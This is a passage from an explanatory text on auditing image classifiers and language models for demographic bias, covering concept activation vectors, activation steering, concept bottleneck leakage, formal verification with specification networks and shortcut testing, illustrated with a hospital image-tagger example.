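A neural network processes a picture in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. These work like coordinates, so every picture corresponds to a point in a space. If pictures of women tend to lie on one side of this space and pictures of men on the other, then "woman" corresponds to a direction. Suppose a layer of the hospital's tagger has only two activations, which average (0.2, 0.9) for women and (0.8, 0.1) for men. The difference is

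v = (0.2, 0.9) − (0.8, 0.1) = (−0.6, 0.8),

and adding v to the activations for a man's picture moves them towards those for women. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of activations, but the arithmetic is the same.

With language models, the auditor uses texts instead of pictures. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) describes a simple method for finding a gender direction. The method takes pairs of texts such as "He is" and "She is", subtracts one text's activations from the other's in each pair, and keeps the direction along which the differences vary most.

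### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early test of this kind for image classifiers. The auditor collects pictures that show a concept and others that do not, then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart by their activations at one layer of the audited model. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary between the sets.

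The test measures how the score for a label changes when the activations move slightly along v. If a stands for the activations and h(a) for the score that the remaining layers compute from them, the sensitivity for picture x is the directional derivative

S(x) = lim [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v,

where the limit is for ε approaching zero. Suppose the gradient of the "doctor" score in the example above is (0.5, −0.25). Then S = 0.5 × (−0.6) + (−0.25) × 0.8 = −0.5, so a step of 0.1 towards "woman" lowers the score by about 0.05. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains the method with nearly the same question, whether the concept "woman" mattered for the "doctorness" of a picture.

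To summarise a whole class, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues report the share of its pictures for which S is positive. The share does not depend on the size of S, so a tagger with a slope of −0.001 for every doctor gets the same result as one with a slope of −0.5. Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector, so the researchers train the vector repeatedly, typically 500 times, with different random pictures for comparison. They keep the concept only if the resulting shares differ consistently from one half.

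In two widely used image classifiers, a concept test showed that "female" was highly relevant to the label "apron", although neither classifier had gender among its labels. To check the test, the researchers trained networks on pictures with captions written into them and estimated how much each network relied on the caption. The test results closely matched these estimates. When 50 people used saliency maps to judge which concept was more important, they were right only 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

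### Whether a group corresponds to one direction

Tests like these assume that a straight line through the space captures the concept. Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer checked this in *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models* (2026) for a wide range of identity groups, using eight datasets and language models from eleven families. For each combination, they trained a linear classifier and a small neural network to recognise the group from the model's last layer. If the groups were encoded along curves, the small network should have done better than the linear classifier.

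On most datasets, the small network did not outperform the linear classifier, which was very slightly better overall. The exceptions included Jigsaw, a large set of online comments, and TwitterAAE, a set of tweets labelled by dialect. On TwitterAAE, OpenAI's embedding models gave results no better than guessing, perhaps because their last layer does not retain information about dialect.

Even when a line is the best available description of a concept, it can be a poor one. In the same experiments, linear classifiers recognised gender in short biographies almost perfectly but did badly at identifying the groups that hateful posts targeted. An earlier paper, *Evaluating Concept Discovery Methods for Sensitive Attributes in Language Models* by Schröder, Schulz and Hammer, found that concept vectors also transfer poorly between datasets. Vectors trained on the biographies reached an F₁ score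 of 0.91 on other biographies, while vectors trained on different datasets reached only 0.45 on them. The biographies reveal gender mainly through pronouns, so a vector trained on them may represent the words "he" and "she" more than the broader concept of gender. The concept methods in that study also captured gender and religion better than race and disability.

### A steering audit step by step

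A derivative describes an infinitesimal change. In activation steering, the auditor makes an actual change to the activations and lets the model finish its computation. Cyberey and colleagues turned this into an audit of language models, which works as follows:

1. Run the model on texts that express the concept to different degrees. For gender, they used sentences that ChatGPT had written to reflect stereotypes and typical traits. For race, they used sentences in African American Language and mainstream White English.
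2. Compute a direction from the activations, measured relative to those for neutral texts. Each text's weight depends on how much more probable the model finds one group than the other, so the direction follows the model's own associations and not the dataset's labels.
3. Use a separate set of texts to choose the layer and scale the direction. After scaling, values from −1 to 1 should cover the range that the model shows on real texts.
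4. Take the inputs for the decision under test and delete or neutralise any explicit mention of the attribute.
5. For each input, remove whatever lies along the direction already and add a chosen amount λ.
6. Record the output for λ = −1, −0.8, and so on up to 1, and fit a straight line. Its slope is the sensitivity.

The formula for step 5 is

h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv, where ρ = (h − h₀) · v̂.

Here h is the list of activations for the input, h₀ is the average for neutral texts, v is the scaled direction and v̂ is that direction with length 1. The number ρ measures how strongly the model already represents the input as, say, feminine. Subtracting ρv̂ puts every input at the same neutral point, and λ then moves it towards one group or the other.

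The auditor chooses a threshold ε and compares the slope S with it. If the model must ignore the concept, it passes when |S| ≤ ε. If it must use the concept, as an admissions model should use an applicant's grades, it passes when |S| ≥ ε. The experiments cover only concepts that the model should ignore.

The slope is the change per unit of λ, and the distance from −1 to 1 is two units. If an applicant's chance of a "bad" credit rating falls steadily from 45 percent at the masculine end to 35 percent at the feminine end, the total change is −10 percentage points and the slope is −5 points per unit. A word swap measures the total difference between two versions of a prompt, so its result is on a different scale from the slope. An auditor can compare the signs of the two numbers, but their ratio means little.

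### Credit, convictions, admissions and diagnoses

Cyberey and colleagues applied the method to four simulated decisions. Credit scoring gave the clearest case for steering. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the average probability of a "bad" rating when gender was shifted towards women. A negative number means the model rated women as better risks. One steering column uses a direction from the ChatGPT sentences. The other uses a direction from a dataset in which people whose gender was recorded wrote about their own or an assumed racial identity. The last column uses only names that belong almost entirely to one sex.

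| Model | Gender stated in the prompt | Steering, ChatGPT sentences | Steering, identity texts | Strongly gendered names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −5.11 | −4.82 | −4.26 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.36 | −0.93 | −2.94 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | 1.10 | −3.66 | −2.15 | −1.84 |

An auditor who changed only the stated gender would have judged Llama-3.1-8B nearly neutral and got the direction of the bias wrong for Fin-Llama3-8B, the model specialised in finance. Steering did not always reveal more bias than changing the stated gender. For Qwen2.5-7B, the paper gives two inconsistent sets of figures, but both methods' results lie between −1.2 and −1.8 in each set.

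For convictions, the steering results disagree with the tests on raw inputs. The next table gives the change in the conviction rate towards Black defendants.

| Model | Dialect swapped | Steering, dialect sentences | Steering, identity texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B | 2.91 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

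Steering towards "Black" raised the conviction rate in every model, most of all in Saul-7B, the one trained on legal documents.

Both methods found little bias in admissions and medical questions, with most differences below one point. Cyberey and colleagues included these tasks partly to show that steering does not find bias in every task. In admissions, steering sometimes found less bias than an input test. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, Qwen2.5-7B favoured Black applicants by 3.18 points, but the steering slopes were only 0.88 and 0.14.

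### Checking the slopes against real inputs

A steering result is more convincing if some ordinary input has the same effect. The names in the credit experiment provide such a check. Cyberey and colleagues first measured each name's position along the gender direction. This position correlated with the share of girls among American babies given that name, with coefficients from 0.70 to 0.82 depending on the model. So the direction tracks something about gender that the researchers had not put into it.

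In the loan applications, more strongly gendered names widened the gap for Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Fin-Llama3-8B. The gap had the same sign as the steering result in all four models, and for Llama-3.1-8B it was close to the steering slope. This is good evidence that Llama-3.1-8B relies on gender in credit decisions and that stating the gender outright failed to reveal this.

No such evidence supports the conviction results for three of the models. Swapping the dialect and stating the defendant's race both had the opposite effect. The models did not always recognise the intended group from dialect, but that cannot explain the result when the prompt named the race. Training against bias may have taught the models to compensate when the word "black" appears, in which case steering could reveal a reliance on race that the word suppresses. Another possible explanation is that the race direction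 contains something other than race.

The researchers also checked whether steering disturbs the model's use of other information. For each column of a loan application, such as credit history, they computed a Sobol' index,

Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y),

which is the share of the variation in the output y that column xᵢ explains by itself. For the five most influential columns, steering changed the index by at most 0.01. Stating the gender changed it by up to 0.02, and adding names by up to 0.07. Steering therefore left the model's use of credit history and the other columns almost intact.

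But this check cannot show that the direction contains only gender. If it also contained "low income", steering might raise every applicant's risk by the same amount. Adding a constant to y leaves both variances unchanged, so all the indices would stay the same.

### What else a direction can contain

A concept's direction includes any average difference between the groups of examples used to compute it. Suppose the hospital's auditor computes the direction for "woman" from staff photographs in which 30 percent of the women and 70 percent of the men wear white coats. One activation is 1 for women and 0 for men, and another is 1 for people in coats and 0 for everyone else. The direction is the average difference between women and men, (1, −0.4).

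A tagger that ignores sex might compute its "doctor" score as 0.1 plus 0.7 times the coat activation. Adding the "woman" direction lowers the coat activation by 0.4, and so lowers the score by 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. The auditor would then find a large dependence on "woman", although the tagger responds only to coats. The auditor can avoid this by choosing examples in which as many women as men wear coats. This is the same remedy as matching slices and has the same limits.

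Real vectors show signs of including associated concepts. When Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because chief executives wear suits. Cyberey and colleagues include such associations on purpose, because they want the direction to cover stereotyped traits and occupations as well as pronouns. Their slope therefore measures more than whether the model treats a woman differently from an otherwise identical man. Steering an applicant towards "feminine" may also make the model's activations represent the applicant as gentler or more likely to be a nurse. For race, a direction derived from dialect may include informality or reading level, which Tonneau and colleagues found could predict models' answers.

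The results also depend on which texts are used to find the direction. Saul-7B's conviction slope was 19.66 with the dialect sentences and 4.62 with the identity texts, so with a threshold of 5 points it would fail the first audit and pass the second. The two directions came from different layers and had different scales, which probably explains much of the gap. For the other three models, the two conviction slopes were within 0.6 points of each other. Even nearly parallel directions can give different slopes. In credit scoring, Ministral-8B's two gender directions had a cosine similarity of 0.89, but their slopes were −2.36 and −0.93.

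An auditor should derive the concept's direction from at least two unrelated sources and fix the layer and scale before seeing any results. Steering along a concept that ought to matter, such as a good credit history, would also help. If that does not change the output, then finding no change for gender is not evidence that the classifier is neutral.

### Pushing the model further than any input would

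In the coat example, a person without a coat gets a coat activation of −0.4, a value that no photograph produces. Steering can likewise put a model in a state that never occurs in use, where its answers may reveal little about how it treats people. Cyberey and colleagues limit this risk by keeping λ within a range set by real texts, though they acknowledge that those texts may not resemble the inputs in an actual audit.

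In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. The model approved 27.13 percent of the applications with Black names and 27.27 percent of those with White names. It made different decisions within only 22 pairs, favouring the White name in 12 and the Black name in 10.

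The average difference in activations between the two versions nevertheless grew from layer to layer until just before the end. The researchers multiplied this difference by up to 40 and added it to the activations of 32 approved applications with White names. In some of the middle layers, the largest multiple turned nearly all the approvals into denials. Steering approved applications with Black names the opposite way had little effect, and so did steering denied applications in either direction to turn them into approvals.

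Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model keeps a racial signal that could affect its decisions and suppresses it unevenly. But the average difference between groups was only about 1 percent of the size of the activations, so a push of 40 times that difference was about 40 percent. No name in the experiment changed the activations by nearly that much. When the researchers repeated the test with pairs of names from the same racial group, far fewer decisions changed. This supports their conclusion, although the differences within a group were also much smaller, so the same multiple gave a weaker push. An equally large push in an unrelated direction would have been a stricter control.

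The pattern differed in other models. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering worked best on applications with Black names. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering produced no reliable reversals, because it left less than half of the model's probability on the two permitted answers, "approve" and "deny". The model was then no longer doing the task, so a changed answer would have meant little.

The size of an internal difference also poorly predicts what a model will do. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair on the Surface?*, asked six families of language models to recommend books, films and games to users with identical histories, changing only a statement such as "The user is a woman". They measured how much the activations changed and how much the recommended lists differed. Across users, the correlation between the two rarely exceeded 0.22. Steering shrank the internal differences by up to a factor of eight,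 but the recommendations differed more than before in every condition tested.

If a concept produces large differences inside the model but the outputs are equal, the model encodes the concept but has not been shown to rely on it. This is a reason to search for inputs that reveal an effect on the output, as the names did in credit scoring. If a thorough search finds none, the auditor has shown that somebody with access to the model's internals could make it discriminate. That matters for security but is not evidence that the model treats applicants unequally now.

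### Using gradients to find concepts nobody has named

Steering requires the auditor to name the concept first. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, look for suspicious concepts in an image classifier without any labels for groups such as women and men. They need only pictures with correct class labels, including some that the classifier gets wrong. Their method works on one class at a time:

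1. Collect the pictures that the classifier put in this class, cut them into patches, and record the activations for each patch.
2. Break the activations down into a small number of concept vectors, such that adding these up in various positive amounts approximately reproduces each patch.
3. Take the pictures that the classifier wrongly left out of the class or wrongly put into it. For each, move the activations a step in the direction that reduces the error, a′ = a − d∇L, where L is the loss (a measure of the error) and d is the size of the step. The network's weights stay the same.
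4. Check which concepts this step switches on or off.

The idea is that a picture of a waterbird already shows a bird with the right beak and feet. If the classifier leaves it out of the class because the background is a forest, the easiest correction is to add "sea". If it wrongly labels a landbird on a beach "waterbird", the easiest correction is to remove "sea". The bias score of a concept is

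S = ½ (E_FN + E_FP),

where E_FN is the share of wrongly excluded pictures in which the step switches the concept on, minus the share in which it switches it off. E_FP is the reverse for wrongly included pictures. A concept that the step adds to 70 percent of the first kind and removes from 50 percent of the second, with no changes the other way, scores 0.60. Vitry and colleagues treat anything above 0.55 as a likely bias.

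In one set of bird pictures, the background matched the type of bird in 95 percent of the training images. The high-scoring concepts were mostly backgrounds, and suppressing them raised accuracy on the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy from 45.9 to 63.8 percent. Suppressing the same number of randomly chosen concepts did not help.

The results for people are less clear. On CelebA, the classifier was trained to recognise blond hair on pictures in which blondness and gender were strongly linked. The method found concepts that correlated only weakly with gender (0.16 on average, against 0.12 for other concepts) and seemed to represent the shape and length of hair. Suppressing them raised accuracy for the group the classifier served least accurately from 43.4 to 53.8 percent. Suppressing random concepts gave 45.4 percent on average, but the results varied so much between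 runs that the comparison is weak evidence.

Hair length is a plausible finding, since Jung, Yu and colleagues' CelebA networks also responded to it. But the method would not give an auditor a concept called "woman". Vitry and colleagues suggest that small patches cannot capture a trait spread over the whole picture, and age would probably be hard to capture for the same reason. The method also needs enough mistakes to learn from. It only lists candidates, so someone still has to decide whether "long hair" stands in for sex.

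### Concept bottlenecks still leak gender

Developers can also control which concepts a classifier uses by building it as a concept bottleneck model, which can base its label only on its scores for a list of named concepts. If the list for the hospital's tagger contained "white coat", "badge" and "stethoscope" but nothing about people, the tagger would seem unable to respond to a person's sex.

Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, tested this on 20,792 photographs of people doing 200 activities, such as frying. GPT-3 proposed the concepts, mostly objects and places, and CLIP scored how well each one fitted a picture. To measure bias, they checked how well somebody could guess a person's gender from the model's label for the activity. They then subtracted the result for a hypothetical model that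 performs equally well but makes its mistakes at random, and called the difference bias amplification.

| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network on CLIP's image representation | 44.10% | 8.68% |
| Concept bottleneck | 41.51% | 8.19% |
| Bottleneck using only the strongest concepts in each picture | 43.35% | 7.84% |
| The same, trained to hide gender | 42.69% | 6.29% |

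The ordinary bottleneck removed only about a twentieth of the bias because of leakage, meaning that concept scores carry information beyond what their names suggest. CLIP gives a stove a score with many decimals rather than marking it present or absent, and small variations in hundreds of such scores can together reveal a person's gender. For one picture of frying, 332 concepts contributed to the label. The 307 weakest together contributed about as much as the top eight, and when the researchers kept only the top 25, the label changed to "cooking".

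The names of the concepts don't reliably show what information the model uses. When Tong and colleagues trained the bottleneck to predict gender instead of activities, its strongest concepts for men included "a necktie" and "a surgeon", but also "clay" and "a mat". They removed the concepts that a language model had rated as most biased and retrained the classifier, but its bias did not fall. They think the classifier learned to get the same information from the remaining concepts. Setting the biased concepts to zero without retraining lowered the bias by at most half a point.

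The best version in the table was trained against an adversary that tried to guess gender from its output, and it showed 28 percent less bias than the ordinary network. Bottlenecks with concepts that experts chose and labelled by hand may leak less, since Tong and colleagues attribute part of the problem to vague concepts and noisy scores. An auditor whose hospital buys this kind of tagger still has to compare its labels for women and men in white coats, because reading its list of concepts isn't enough to clear it.

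## Proving that a property holds for every input that fits a concept

An auditor can compare any number of photographs of women and men in white coats, and the hospital's tagger could still treat the next pair differently. In the loan example, 299 random pairs without a change of label made it likely that age matters in fewer than 1 percent of pairs, but could not show that it never matters. Formal verification can sometimes prove that a property holds for every input the property covers. It uses a verifier, a program that reads a network's weights and, unless it runs out of time, produces either a proof or a counterexample, which is an input that violates the property.

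### Verifying fairness for a table column

*FairQuant* (2024) applies the column-flip condition either to one given applicant or to every possible applicant. A verifier can work directly with both versions. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2023) puts two copies of a network into one logical formula and uses a solver to search for two rows that differ only in the protected column but get different labels. If no such rows exist, the network is fair for every possible applicant.

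The search is slow because each neuron splits the problem into two cases. A typical neuron outputs the sum of its weighted inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU, so n neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases. Biswas and Rajan tried 25 small networks, the largest with 318 neurons, and an ordinary solver settled only one within 30 hours. They then divided the possible applicants into regions and removed the neurons that stay at zero throughout a region, which settled 19 networks within 30 minutes each. Of the eight networks trained on bank marketing data, seven depended on age and the eighth remained undecided.

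This approach requires an input field that encodes the trait and whose value can be changed. *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification* (2022) covers only data with an explicit field for a trait such as race, gender or age. To verify a property about people who look elderly in images, an auditor would need a formula over pixels that is true of every picture of such a person and of no other picture. That formula would itself recognise people who look elderly, so there would be no need to train a network to recognise age.

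### Using a second network as the definition

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of proving that a self-driving car's network, f, brakes whenever a stop sign is in view. Nobody can list all the pixel patterns that show a stop sign, so they train another network, g, to recognise stop signs and use it in place of a definition in the logical formula to be proved. They call g a specification network. The method is "neuro-symbolic" because it combines neural networks with logic.

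They write such properties in an assertion language with three parts:

{ x₁ = x₂ }

y₁ ← f(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← g(x₂)

{ y₂ = yes → y₁ = decelerate }

The first line is the precondition, which restricts the inputs. Here it requires both networks to receive the same picture. The middle line runs the networks and stores their outputs. The last line is the postcondition, which must then be true.

An existing verifier can check this after a translation:

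1. Give every neuron in both networks a variable for its output.
2. For each neuron, add a formula that fixes this variable. If Y is the weighted sum of the neuron's inputs and X is its output, then X = 0 when Y ≤ 0, and X = Y when Y > 0.
3. Join these formulas to the precondition and to the negation of the postcondition.
4. Ask the solver for numbers that satisfy everything at once. If there are none, the property holds for every input. If there are some, the values of the input variables are a counterexample.

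Suppose a toy picture has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, with values between 0 and 1. The specification network outputs "badge" when x₁ ≥ 0.6, and the tagger outputs "doctor" when max(0, x₁ − 0.2x₂) ≥ 0.3. To disprove the property "every picture with a badge gets the label 'doctor'", the solver must find a picture with x₁ ≥ 0.6 and a tagger score below 0.3. When x₁ ≥ 0.6, the score is at least 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the property holds for all the infinitely many pictures with a badge. If the tagger subtracted 0.5x₂ instead, the picture (0.6, 1) would score 0.1 and be a counterexample.

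### Results on digits and traffic signs

Xie and colleagues built their verifier on Marabou, an existing tool, and tested it on handwritten digits and German traffic signs. They used ten classes from each dataset and checked three properties:

| Property | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| If g recognises class c, f outputs c | Counterexamples, one timeout | Proved for every network |
| If a picture resembles the training data and f outputs c, f is confident | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |
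| f and g compute nearly the same function | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |

Of the 2,200 verification tasks, only the 50 for the first property on traffic signs ended in a proof. The researchers had not trained the networks to satisfy any of the properties, so the many counterexamples are unsurprising. They attribute the proofs to the low resolution of the traffic sign images, which they had shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels.

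Another possible explanation is that g never recognises anything, in which case the first property holds because no picture meets its condition. The paper does not report how accurate the specification networks were, and those for the traffic signs had only three layers of five neurons each. An auditor can rule out this explanation by using the solver to find a picture that g recognises.

### A no-stereotype property for the hospital's tagger

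The tagger f should give two pictures the same label if they agree on the task-relevant concepts and differ in sex. With a white coat and a badge as the task concepts, the property needs three specification networks, each applied to both pictures x and x′:

{ true }

y ← f(x) ∧ s ← g_sex(x) ∧ c ← g_coat(x) ∧ b ← g_badge(x)

∧ y′ ← f(x′) ∧ s′ ← g_sex(x′) ∧ c′ ← g_coat(x′) ∧ b′ ← g_badge(x′)

{ (s ≠ s′ ∧ c = c′ ∧ b = b′) → y = y′ }

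The concepts have to appear in the postcondition because a precondition can only mention raw inputs. The formula contains eight networks, counting copies.

If both sexes occur with each combination of concepts, a tagger with this property can base its label only on the coat and the badge. The two pictures need not show the same person or place, so the tagger must give the same label to any woman and any man who both wear a coat without a badge. Two such women must each get the same label as the man, so they must also get the same label as each other. The same reasoning applies to men and to the other combinations, so everyone with the same combination must get the same label.

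This demand is reasonable only if the coat and the badge determine who is a doctor. Suppose 100 people in the hospital's pictures wear a coat without a badge, and 60 of them are doctors and 40 are nurses. A tagger with the property has to label all 100 alike, so it makes at least 40 mistakes. Even a tagger that labels everyone "nurse" satisfies the property. A better tagger might use stethoscopes to tell the doctors from the nurses, but it would violate the property once it correctly labelled a female doctor and a male nurse from this group, even if it ignored sex.

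The auditor could add concepts until they determine the label, but each one adds two more networks to the formula. Restricting the property to clear cases is easier, for example by requiring that f outputs "doctor" whenever a specification network detects a badge that reads "surgeon". This version needs one picture and two networks. Although sex is not part of the property, a proof would cover both women and men whose badges the specification network detects. It would not cover people without a readable badge, for whom a stereotype probably matters most.

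### What the proof inherits from the specification networks

If the specification network misses badges that long hair partly covers, the proof does not apply to those pictures. The tagger could label everyone in them "nurse" and still pass, and most of these people would probably be women. Verification makes labeller error worse in one respect, because the solver searches all possible inputs and not just the photographs in a test set. It can therefore reach any strange pattern that the specification network mistakes for a badge, and the network can make such mistakes even if it is highly accurate on ordinary photographs.

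To reduce such errors, Xie and colleagues recommend training the specification network on different data from that used for the network under test, and preferably with a different architecture. They also suggest that regulators or certification bodies could supply reference networks. A shared reference would at least stop a vendor from choosing a specification network that makes its own product pass.

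The wide search also produces many useless counterexamples. When Xie and colleagues checked the confidence property on digits without requiring the picture to resemble the training data, the counterexamples were often random noise, and none looked close to a real digit. The original version of the property admits only pictures that an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild typical pictures, can rebuild accurately. The two counterexamples they show from that version look much more like digits. But the autoencoder's definition of a realistic picture is learned too, and it can also be wrong.

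### Proofs about one person's photograph

Nobody seems to have used specification networks to prove a property about age or sex. Later work on verified fairness has often used tabular data, where such attributes are columns. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025), for example, aims to train networks that are provably fair over the entire input space, with age as a protected column in census, bank and credit data.

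The closest thing to a verified demographic concept in photographs is probably an earlier method by Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*. It avoids comparing unrelated people by varying one trait, such as skin tone or age, in a single portrait:

1. Convert the portrait into a list of numbers, z, with Glow, a generative model that can also turn such a list back into a picture.
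2. Find a direction a for the trait, for instance by subtracting the average list for people without pale skin from the average for people with it.
3. Treat all the portraits on the line segment z + t·a, with t between −ε and ε, as versions of the same person.
4. Train a second network to give these versions nearly the same internal representation. By sampling its outputs under random noise, calculate a radius within which all the versions lie.
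5. Calculate in a similar way how far the representation can move before the final label changes. If this distance is larger than the radius, every version gets the same label.

For example, if all the versions lie within 0.4 of a central point and the label stays the same within 0.6 of that point, the person gets a certificate. The method certified up to 90 percent more people than the baselines.

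Each certificate covers one person and holds only with high probability. It also depends on how Glow represents the trait. A direction for age may include glasses or a change of expression, just as a direction for "woman" can include the absence of a white coat, and the certificate does not cover changes that the line leaves out. The method certifies a new system built from Glow and the specially trained network, so the hospital could not use it to certify a tagger it had already bought.

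*Deeper Notions of Correctness in Image-Based DNNs* (Toledo, Shriver and colleagues, 2023) states properties about entities, the things a picture shows, such as a face, hair or a car. One property is that a classifier's gender label must not depend on skin colour. A detector marks the pixels of the face, and a small added network tints them within a range of skin tones before the picture reaches the classifier. The auditor can then search over a few colour settings instead of all the pixels.

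They applied this to a gender classifier trained on FairFace, using 8,417 photographs. Changing the skin colour changed the gender label in at least 437 of them (5.2 percent), and changing the hair colour did so in at least 502 (6.0 percent). They searched for violations with attack programs and did not attempt proofs, so the search may have missed violations in the remaining photographs. Toledo and colleagues also point out that when the detector marks a face badly, a test produces a false alarm, which a person can notice by looking at the picture, while a proof produces a false guarantee.

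### Comparing the strength of two concepts

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, use CLIP to define concepts, which avoids training a specification network for each one. The basic statement in their language is that one concept is stronger in a picture than another. A typical property is

predict(truck) → wheels > ears,

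which means that whenever the classifier says "truck", the picture must match captions about wheels better than captions about ears.

A linear map fitted from the classifier's internal representation w to CLIP's representation, z = Mw + d, makes this provable. The classifier tested, a ResNet18, computes its label from w in one linear step, so the solver only has to search for a w that gets the label "truck" while z lies closer to "ears" than to "wheels". The search involves only linear constraints, which take seconds to solve, and leaves out most of the network.

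The solver needs a range for w. Mangal and colleagues took a set of pictures and let each of the 512 numbers in w vary between its lowest and highest value in that set. Ranges that covered a whole class contained many violations, often because they included combinations that no real picture produces. Smaller ranges did better, but of the 21 tried for trucks and cars, only three satisfied all the tested properties, and each of those was a single point. They acknowledge that nobody knows how to define exactly which inputs are realistic.

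The proofs also depend on CLIP and on the linear map, which is imperfect. In one example, CLIP correctly recognised a plane from the picture itself but misclassified it as a ship from the mapped representation. CLIP's stereotypes about hair would be a further problem for the hospital.

Comparing the strengths of concepts also works better for pictures of trucks than for pictures of people. A truck has no ears, so a strong signal for "ears" suggests an error. But "white coat" and "man" are both correct for a portrait of a male doctor in a white coat. Even if "white coat" is the stronger concept in every picture labelled "doctor", the tagger may still use the person's sex to choose that label.

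### Writing the condition in plain language

All these methods require the auditor to write formulas. *Vehicle* (2024) makes this easier with a language for describing properties in terms of the problem. Software then translates the descriptions for training and verification tools. *Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) goes further and starts from an ordinary sentence, such as "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded." A language model extracts the object and the change from it, a detector finds the object in a given picture, and a program writes the query for the verifier.

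The language models identified the object and the change correctly in 85 to 100 percent of cases. The detector found the object in the picture in only 55 percent of cases with its best setting, though at least one setting succeeded in 83 percent. Someone has to pick the correct result to reach the higher figure, and the procedure includes a step in which the user approves the location. Without this check, the verifier could prove a statement about the wrong part of the picture.

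For tabular data, the method can handle a condition such as "The credit decision should not change for applicants younger than 50." For pictures, it supports nine changes, including removing an object, adding noise and adjusting brightness. The hospital could check whether the classifier gives a doctor the same label when the badge is removed, but none of the nine changes makes a person look older or changes their apparent sex. Each proof also covers only variations of one picture.

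### The cost of verifying large models

The traffic-sign networks took 256 numbers as input. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has nearly 600 times as many, and networks that classify such photographs well have far more neurons than those in Xie and colleagues' experiments. The specification networks add to the computation because the solver has to analyse them as well. Peychev and colleagues handle larger networks by accepting a small probability of error, and Mangal and colleagues do so by examining only the last step.

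The problem is more severe for the large models that now often replace specialised classifiers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin, Neider and colleagues, October 2026) describes severe difficulties with scale and specification in verifying such models directly. It recommends having the model describe what it perceives in explicit statements, passing these to a simpler component, and verifying that component instead. In the hospital, a large model could report "white coat, badge reads surgeon", and a short program could turn this into a label. It would be easy to prove that the program ignores sex, but the large model might still misread women's badges more often than men's, and the auditor would have to test for that with photographs.

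### Scoring whole classes of equivalent items

A weaker guarantee is possible without analysing a network. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, study online platforms that must keep their score for harmful recommendations low. A platform could improve its score by showing the same harmful post with milder wording. They propose that the auditor publish groups of equivalent items and give every item the worst score in its group, so that changing the wording alone no longer improves the score.

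An auditor could adapt this to a classifier by grouping equivalent versions of a test item, such as several phrasings of the same job application, and recording a failure for the whole group if any version fails. The result would hold for every listed version but no others. The versions must also be equivalent. Burnat and Davidson show that when a group mixes harmful and harmless items, the guarantee must allow for that error. They also show that an average rate of agreement between annotators is not enough to set the allowance, because a platform could concentrate on the few items that the annotators got wrong.

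## Telling a stereotype from a justified use of age or sex

In some tasks age and sex are evidence, so a classifier that relies on them is not necessarily stereotyping. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from medicine: breast cancer is more common in women, and melanoma is more common in people with lighter skin. A diagnostic model that ignored such facts might become less accurate, but one that relied too heavily on them would miss atypical patients, such as men with breast cancer.

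### How much weight age deserves

Suppose an eye disease affects 2 percent of patients aged 40 and 10 percent of those aged 75. A photograph shows a sign that is nine times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. By Bayes' rule,

odds of disease given the sign = odds before seeing the sign × 9.

For the 40-year-old, this gives odds of (2/98) × 9 = 0.18, a probability of about 16 percent. For the 75-year-old, it gives odds of (10/90) × 9 = 1, a probability of 50 percent. The two estimates differ only because of age, and both are correct.

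Now suppose the developer recruited mostly young people as healthy controls, so that 30 percent of the 75-year-olds in the training data have the disease. A model that learned this rate would give the older patient a 79 percent probability of disease. The extra 29 points come from the recruitment and give the doctor no information about the patient. Brown and colleagues warn that a model may give an attribute too much weight at the expense of more direct clinical evidence, which they call stereotyping. An auditor therefore has to judge how large an age effect is, as well as whether there is one.

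### Shortcut testing step by step

Brown and colleagues define a shortcut as an effect of the attribute that makes a model less fair without considerably improving its performance. The user decides what counts as "considerably". Their main example is a network that looks for effusion, or fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. The test works as follows:

1. Measure encoding. Freeze the network's internal layers and train a linear predictor to estimate the patient's age from the last of them. A smaller average error means stronger encoding. A network trained only to predict age was wrong by 6.4 years on average, and guessing the mean age for everyone was wrong by 13.6 years.
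2. Measure unfairness. Fit one logistic curve that relates age to the chance of a positive result among patients with effusion, and another among patients without it. If β₁ and β₀ are the slopes per year, the unfairness is s = (|β₁| + |β₀|)/2. This is a version of separation for a continuous trait.
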